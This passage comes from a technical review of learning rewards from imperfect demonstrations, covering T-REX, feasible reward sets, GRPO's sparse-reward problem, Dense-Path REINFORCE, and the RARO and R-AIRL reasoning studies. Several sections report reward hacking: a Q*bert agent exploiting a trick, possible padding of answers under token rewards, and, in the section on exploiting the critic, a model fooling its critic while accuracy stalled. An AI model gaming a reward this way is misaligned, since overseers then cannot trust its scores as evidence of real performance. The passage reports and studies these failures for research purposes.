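Whether this helps depends on how much the algorithm can pool data across cells. The expert who pressed the wrong button once, in cell 10, made 29 correct presses. If the algorithm infers a single preference for going forward over going back in all cells, the best fit makes forward better by $\log 29 \approx 3.4$ in units of $1/\beta$, and an agent that maximises this preference leaves in 20 presses instead of the expert's 30. But if the algorithm infers a separate preference for each cell, it has one press of each kind in cell 10 and rates the two buttons there as equally good.

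Repeated mistakes are harder to correct than isolated ones. If the demonstrator had pressed the wrong button in cell 10 three times before pressing the right one, the same algorithm would infer that she prefers the wrong button there.

The expert may also have a good reason for what looks like noise. If she is responding to things the observer can't see, as in the economic models Rawat and Rust describe, an agent that "corrects" her detour ignores information she had.

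### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A person who can't perform a task well may still know a better attempt from a worse one. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such judgements in a method called T-REX. It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a network $\hat r(s)$ so that better ones have higher totals. The network's predicted probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ is better than $\tau_i$ is

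$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}},$$

and training maximises the probability of the given rankings. Any pair with a strict ranking rules out the all-zero reward. The method needs no recorded actions, and it learns the reward before the agent takes a single step.

Suppose someone ranks a 20-press run through the corridor above the 30-press run with the mistake in cell 10. Both runs visit every cell, but the slower one visits cells 1 to 10 twice, so the rewards for those ten cells must add up to less than zero. If all rewards start at zero, one gradient step with a step size of 1 sets each of those ten to −0.5 and leaves cells 11 to 20 at zero. A wrong press anywhere then sends the agent back through cells with negative reward, so the best policy is to go straight out. Matching the expert's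 feature counts would have reproduced the mistake, whereas the reward learned from the ranking penalizes it.

A few rankings are too little data for a large network, so Brown and colleagues train on thousands of pairs of short clips. For most of the Atari games, the clip from the better demonstration starts no earlier than the clip from the worse one, which encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. This again builds a designer's assumption about progress into the reward.

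T-REX was tested on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations for each game and the score hidden from the reward network. The table compares the best demonstration's score with the average scores of agents trained by T-REX, GAIL, and a form of behavioral cloning that doesn't need recorded actions. Each average comes from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning | GAIL |
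|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, which cannot be expected of methods that aim to match the expert. It also worked with imperfect rankings. On Hopper, performance held up with about 15 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. When paid volunteers ranked the Atari demonstrations from videos, they ordered between 63 and 88 per cent of the pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games.

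The learned rewards were not always sound, however. In Pong, the network learned to assign higher rewards to long games without a clear win or loss, apparently because the better demonstrations lasted longer. In Q\*bert, it predicted rewards poorly for high-scoring play, and the agent got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that no demonstration contained. Optimising a doubtful reward happened to raise the true score in Q\*bert, but in Hero it produced an agent that scored nothing.

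These experiments are also weak evidence about sparse rewards. The demonstrations came from agents partly trained on the game's own score, so that score was already good enough to learn from. With demonstrations from novice human players, T-REX beat the best human in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman or in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

### Declaring how bad each expert is

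Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace rankings with a declared limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. For demonstrator $k$, with policy $\pi_k$ and limit $\epsilon_k$, they keep every reward $r$ that satisfies

$$\max_\pi J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_k, r) \leq \epsilon_k.$$

The feasible reward set contains the rewards that pass this test for all demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the test is a set of linear constraints, so the method doesn't need a model of how people make mistakes.

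With $\gamma = 0.95$, the expert who needs 30 presses to leave the corridor earns 0.226 under the goal reward, while a perfect expert earns 0.377, a gap of 0.151. Declaring a limit of 0.16 on this gap keeps the goal reward in the set. A limit of 0.10 excludes it, as does the usual assumption that she is optimal, which allows no gap.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and it shrinks the set if the new demonstrator spends enough time on states and actions that nobody has demonstrated and has a small enough declared limit. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can approach the rewards under which a perfect expert would be optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to perfect. This requires tight limits and demonstrators who fail in ways varied enough that every badly wrong reward makes at least one of them look worse than the declared limit allows. Kim and colleagues also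 construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a constant error while the feasible set becomes accurate. Ranking methods also get no information from comparing two demonstrators who are equally good at different parts of a task.

The guarantees fail if the declared limit is too small, because the set then excludes the true reward. A limit that is too large preserves the guarantees but leaves more wrong rewards in the set. Even an accurate set contains what Kim and colleagues call "degenerate or sparse rewards", including the constant reward, so the algorithm needs a further rule for choosing one reward. They propose such rules and report that experiments in a grid world and in fine-tuning language models agree with the theory.

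### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Noise models, rankings and declared limits all supply information about the expert's competence that her actions don't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that some information of this kind is necessary. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

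Without assumptions about $p$, every reward is compatible with the expert's behaviour. An expert who walks straight out of the corridor may want to leave and be good at it. She may want to stay but plan so badly that she does the opposite. She may have no preferences and simply press those buttons, or she may enjoy each press for its own sake and never think ahead. Watching her in other corridors doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does there. An observer who optimises the wrong reward can do very badly, since for any policy the observer chooses, some compatible reward makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss.

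Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation makes matters worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Every such program also yields the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The explanation that the expert has no preferences and just follows the policy is only slightly longer than that description, so it is among the simplest available. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost no length, so the explanation that the expert wants the opposite is about as simple as the sensible one. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the one without preferences, because it has to describe in detail how people's biases work.

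That last step is a conjecture, supported by evidence that human judgements of rationality are varied and intricate. The rest of the argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one can always invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest program.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set. They cite one promising attempt, which starts with a noisily rational planner and lets it adapt to a person's systematic errors. Another idea is to treat biases as the best use of limited mental resources in the environment where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann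 consider this extremely difficult in practice, and it also assumes that people's goals match evolution's. T-REX's rankings and Kim and colleagues' limits can both serve as simple normative assumptions, because a person states which behaviour is better or how far it is from the best.

The argument is most serious when nobody has written down the true reward. But a designer who wants a robot to leave a corridor needs to know only which buttons the expert pressed, not what she wanted. A reward for each correct press separates the right button from the wrong one in every cell, even though enjoyment of those presses is a poor explanation of a person's behavior. This reward still needs a safeguard against harvesting, in which the robot collects reward repeatedly instead of leaving the corridor.

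## Language models and written demonstrations

A language model can face the same kind of sparse reward as the agent in the corridor. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on mathematics and programming, a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The model may write thousands of words before it receives this single reward. Worked solutions written by people or stronger models can serve as demonstrations. Developers already use them for supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning on text.

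### When every answer in a group fails

The dominant algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples $G$ answers to the same question and compares each answer's mark $r_i$ with the group average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}.$$

Here std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes an answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) more probable if its $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. If all the answers are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

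If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ answers includes both right and wrong ones as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With $p$ at 1 per cent and groups of 16, this is about 15 per cent, and the other 85 per cent of groups are all wrong. At the corridor's odds of one in a million, about one group in 65,000 would contain a success. Groups with only right answers are equally useless, so *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the set of questions a model can still learn from shrinks as the model improves.

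Two popular variants of GRPO treat rare successes differently. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when $k$ of the $G$ answers sampled for a question are right, GRPO's step is the contrast between right and wrong answers multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. This factor is 0.24 for one right answer out of 16 and 0.5 for eight. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which squares the factor to 0.06 and 0.25, so a lone success counts for less. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it has to sample about 108 answers for every group of 16 it keeps, and it still learns nothing from a question the model never solves.

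A graded reward would distinguish between wrong answers. But *CoRPO* (2025) points out that with such a reward, GRPO reinforces any wrong answer that scores above the group average. If three wrong answers score −1, −1 and −0.4, the third becomes more probable. Reinforcing it helps if the score measures progress towards a solution but does harm otherwise. A reward inferred from demonstrations is usually graded, so it carries the same risk.

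### Text as a decision process

Writing an answer can be modeled as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This transition is deterministic, and the designer knows its rule exactly.

Using language models with written demonstrations removes some of the difficulties of IRL. Researchers don't have to estimate transition probabilities, and expert resets, which are awkward with a real robot, only require pasting the beginning of a written solution into the prompt. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 63 per cent of the time, so it solves the whole problem about 1 per cent of the time. If it starts after the expert's first seven steps, it completes the remaining three 25 per cent of the time. The share of groups of 16 attempts in which every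 attempt fails then falls from 85 per cent to 1 per cent.

Inverse reinforcement learning with a language model still requires a search for text that earns a high reward. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the possible texts form a tree like the one in Swamy and colleagues' lower bound, but with thousands of branches at each point instead of two. A pretrained model gives nearly all of these branches very low probability, which is why it sometimes succeeds. But it still has to generate many long answers for every new version of the reward, and the demonstrations still fit many different rewards.

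A language model only adds to its text, so it can't return to an earlier state as the corridor agent does. But survival bias can still affect the length of its answers, because positive token rewards favour long answers and negative ones favour short answers.

### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary fine-tuning already performs a kind of IRL. A language model gives every possible token a raw score before choosing one. Li and colleagues treat these scores as the action values $Q(s,a)$ from which IQ-Learn computes a reward. The log-probability of a token is then $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the soft maximum of the scores.

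IQ-Learn has a simple objective when there is no discounting and no penalty on extreme rewards. For a demonstration of $H$ tokens, it is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0).$$

Each term in square brackets is the implied reward for one token. The value of a finished text is zero, so the expression subtracts each of $V(s_0), \dots, V(s_{H-1})$ exactly once. Pairing each with the $Q$ of the same state gives

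$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which is the log-probability of the demonstration. Fine-tuning maximises the same quantity, so the two objectives are identical.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning recovers a dense reward. Adding the same number to every score in a state leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but moves implied reward from one token to another. Fine-tuning therefore determines only the total reward for a complete answer, which is its log-probability plus a constant for each prompt. That total can be divided densely, with a reward of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ for each token, or sparsely, with nothing until the last token and then the log-probability of the whole answer. Both fit the fine-tuned model equally well, so a designer who wants the dense reward has to choose it.

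The equivalence also gives no reason to expect further training on this reward to help. Maximum entropy IRL assumes that the expert maximises reward plus its own entropy, and a model that does the same with this reward ends up with the probabilities it had after fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is at most $1/\mu$ times the error in the policy, where $\mu$ measures how sharply a penalty on rewards curves. But the equivalence holds only without such a penalty, and the bound becomes infinite as $\mu$ approaches zero. The proof also assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the solution. Under a curved penalty, this makes the solution the reward with the lowest penalty, whatever the expert did. For a squared penalty, that reward is zero everywhere. The theorem is therefore little evidence that a reward extracted from a fine-tuned model is accurate.

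### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li and colleagues' algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, uses a fine-tuned model to improve itself:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the demonstrations. Keep the final version, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and a copy from halfway through, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Start a new policy from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and let it write answers to the same prompts.
3. Give each token the reward $\log\big(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big)$, which is its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under the halfway one.
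4. Update the policy with REINFORCE, weighting each token by the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer.

A token earns a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more probable. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a multiplication by 1.2 to 2.2 in a worked solution, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit.

Li and colleagues subtract the halfway model's log-probabilities because log-probabilities are never positive, so a reward of $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone would favor stopping early. Their theory justifies $\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as a potential-based shaping of the implied reward, but it doesn't cover the subtraction, which can change which answer is best.

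In the corridor, suppose a cloned policy presses the right button with probability 0.8 halfway through fine-tuning and 0.99 at the end. A right press earns $\log(0.99/0.8) \approx 0.21$ and a wrong one $\log(0.01/0.2) \approx -3.0$, so the agent can tell the buttons apart immediately. However, 19 right presses and one wrong press earn about 1.05 in total, so with enough time the agent would circle. A language model could similarly pad its answers with phrases that fine-tuning made more likely. Li and colleagues bound the damage from an inaccurate reward, but the bound subtracts twice the answer length times the largest error on any token. With 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 could cancel a gain of about 20.

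They tested the method on four pretrained models, using 100,000 demonstrations from the public Open-Orca dataset. On three sets of prompts, GPT-4o compared the new model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement. On the fourth, MT-Bench, a judge scored answers from 1 to 10. The numbers in parentheses are win rates for a version that gives the same total reward, but all of it at the end of the answer.

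| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 (57.9) | 62.5 (60.3) | 62.7 (60.8) | 5.74, 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 (55.9) | 55.2 (54.6) | 59.8 (54.0) | 6.83, 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 (46.6) | 60.7 (49.8) | 59.3 (47.3) | 5.23, 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 (65.6) | 58.9 (58.0) | 66.8 (64.5) | 5.32, 5.54 |

Dense-Path REINFORCE also beat two other methods that learn from demonstrations alone, SPIN and GSIL, in every comparison except MT-Bench on Gemma, where GSIL scored 5.56.

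Rewarding each token has a large advantage over the end-only version for Mistral, but often only a point or two elsewhere. In theory, both versions push the model in the same direction on average. They differ only in that the end-only version includes earlier rewards in each token's weight. A token can't affect those rewards, so leaving them out makes the updates less noisy without changing what the model learns to maximise.

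Without the halfway model, 11 of the 12 win rates fell below 50 per cent. So the reward that the shaping argument covers usually made the models worse, and the evidence for the reward that worked comes mainly from these experiments. The experiments measure one model's preferences among answers to general instructions. None of the tasks has a right-or-wrong reward that the model almost never earns, so the results don't show that the method can make training work when every answer in a group fails.

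### Learning a reward for reasoning

Two other studies from late 2025 infer rewards for reasoning tasks. A program can check the answers to most of these tasks, so training on the inferred rewards can be compared directly with training on verified answers.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) adapts the adversarial game behind GAIL. Its method, RARO, needs only the expert's final answers, and the model has to work out the reasoning itself. A critic sees an expert answer and a model answer to the same question, reasons about them in writing, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The model gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer by mistake, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. One language model plays both roles and is trained on both with GRPO.

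*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier on individual tokens and converts the classifier's output into a reward with AIRL's formula. The positive examples are expert solutions and any model solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples are model solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with errors deliberately added. The researchers tried rewarding only the last token, every fifteenth token, or every token.

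The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning, after training on the learned reward and after training on verified answers. The first three rows come from Cai and colleagues. The last three come from Fanconi and colleagues and use the best of their three versions.

| Task and model | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles), Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
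| DeepMath, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects), Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |

When each model gave one answer per question, training on verified answers scored higher than training on the learned reward in every row of the table and in all nine of R-AIRL's combinations of model and task, although some of R-AIRL's differences are within the margin of error. When the models wrote several answers to each Countdown puzzle and a knockout tournament picked one, RARO solved 75.0 per cent, compared with 71.0 per cent after training on verified answers. R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations. With a limit of 2,048 tokens for reasoning, RARO beat fine-tuning on all three of its tasks. One of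 these was poetry writing, where no program can check the answer. GPT-5 preferred the 7B model's poem to the expert's 25 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent after fine-tuning. With only 256 tokens on Countdown, RARO did worse than fine-tuning, solving 33.1 per cent against 40.7.

These results support learning a reward when nobody can write a checker, but they don't show that it helps when a checker exists and almost never returns a 1. Before training, the Countdown model solved 2 per cent of puzzles. If all the puzzles were equally hard, about 72 per cent of its groups of 16 answers would have been all wrong, and more if difficulty varied. Training on verified answers still raised its accuracy to 57.7 per cent. Cai and colleagues report that RARO needed more training iterations than this and that each took 15 per cent longer.

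A critic can also fail to separate the answers in a group. If it classifies all 16 as the model's, each earns 0, as it would from a checker. This is the perfect-classifier problem again, and it is most likely when wrong answers are easy to spot. R-AIRL's continuous scores almost always differ, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so it can magnify tiny differences between equally bad answers.

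R-AIRL also depends heavily on something close to a checker, since the expert's final answer serves as an answer key when a problem has one correct number. In a test on GSM8K with a 3B model, accuracy was 31 per cent when the classifier only separated expert from model solutions, and 56 per cent when it also used agreement with the expert's final answer. The deliberate errors added at most two points to accuracy, though they made the reward better at ranking finished solutions.

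Fanconi and colleagues found that rewarding every token was often the least stable option in their method, R-AIRL. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced accuracy to 38.4 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent for a reward on the last token. Li and colleagues found that token-by-token rewards help, but they freeze their reward, while R-AIRL's classifier keeps changing as the model trains. R-AIRL also averages the token rewards and gives every token in an answer the same weight, so the model doesn't learn from them which step was wrong.

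The token rewards contain some information about where a solution goes wrong. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into correct GSM8K solutions, the sharpest drop in Llama's dense reward came within one token of the error 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. However, the classifier had been trained on the same kinds of errors.

### Exploiting the critic

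The models in both studies sometimes learned to raise their reward without improving their answers. In RARO, the model cycled through tricks that fooled the critic, returning to old ones once the critic could no longer detect them. Cai and colleagues countered this by drawing half of the critic's examples from all the model's past answers. When they removed these past answers, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually declared a tie every time. Every answer then earned the same reward, 0.6, so the model could learn nothing from comparing answers within a group. Accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4 per cent in this version, compared with 41.3 per cent for the full method.

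Fanconi and colleagues plotted the learned reward alongside accuracy on held-out questions and found runs in which the reward rose but accuracy didn't. This happened more often when they rewarded more tokens. They also kept past examples, updated the classifier three times for each update of the model, and capped extreme rewards, although the cap made little difference.

In both studies, the researchers detected the problem by checking answers against known solutions. They also chose which version of each model to keep by its performance on validation questions, so the mathematics results needed some verified answers even though the training reward didn't. Poetry has no such check. The rewards oscillated during training, and a trick that raised the scores from both the critic and GPT-5 would have looked like better writing.

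Verified rewards can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checking program accepts, including wrong answers. But a checker's mistakes stay the same during training, so a designer can look for them in a sample of accepted answers, whereas a critic that trains alongside the model can develop new ones at any time.
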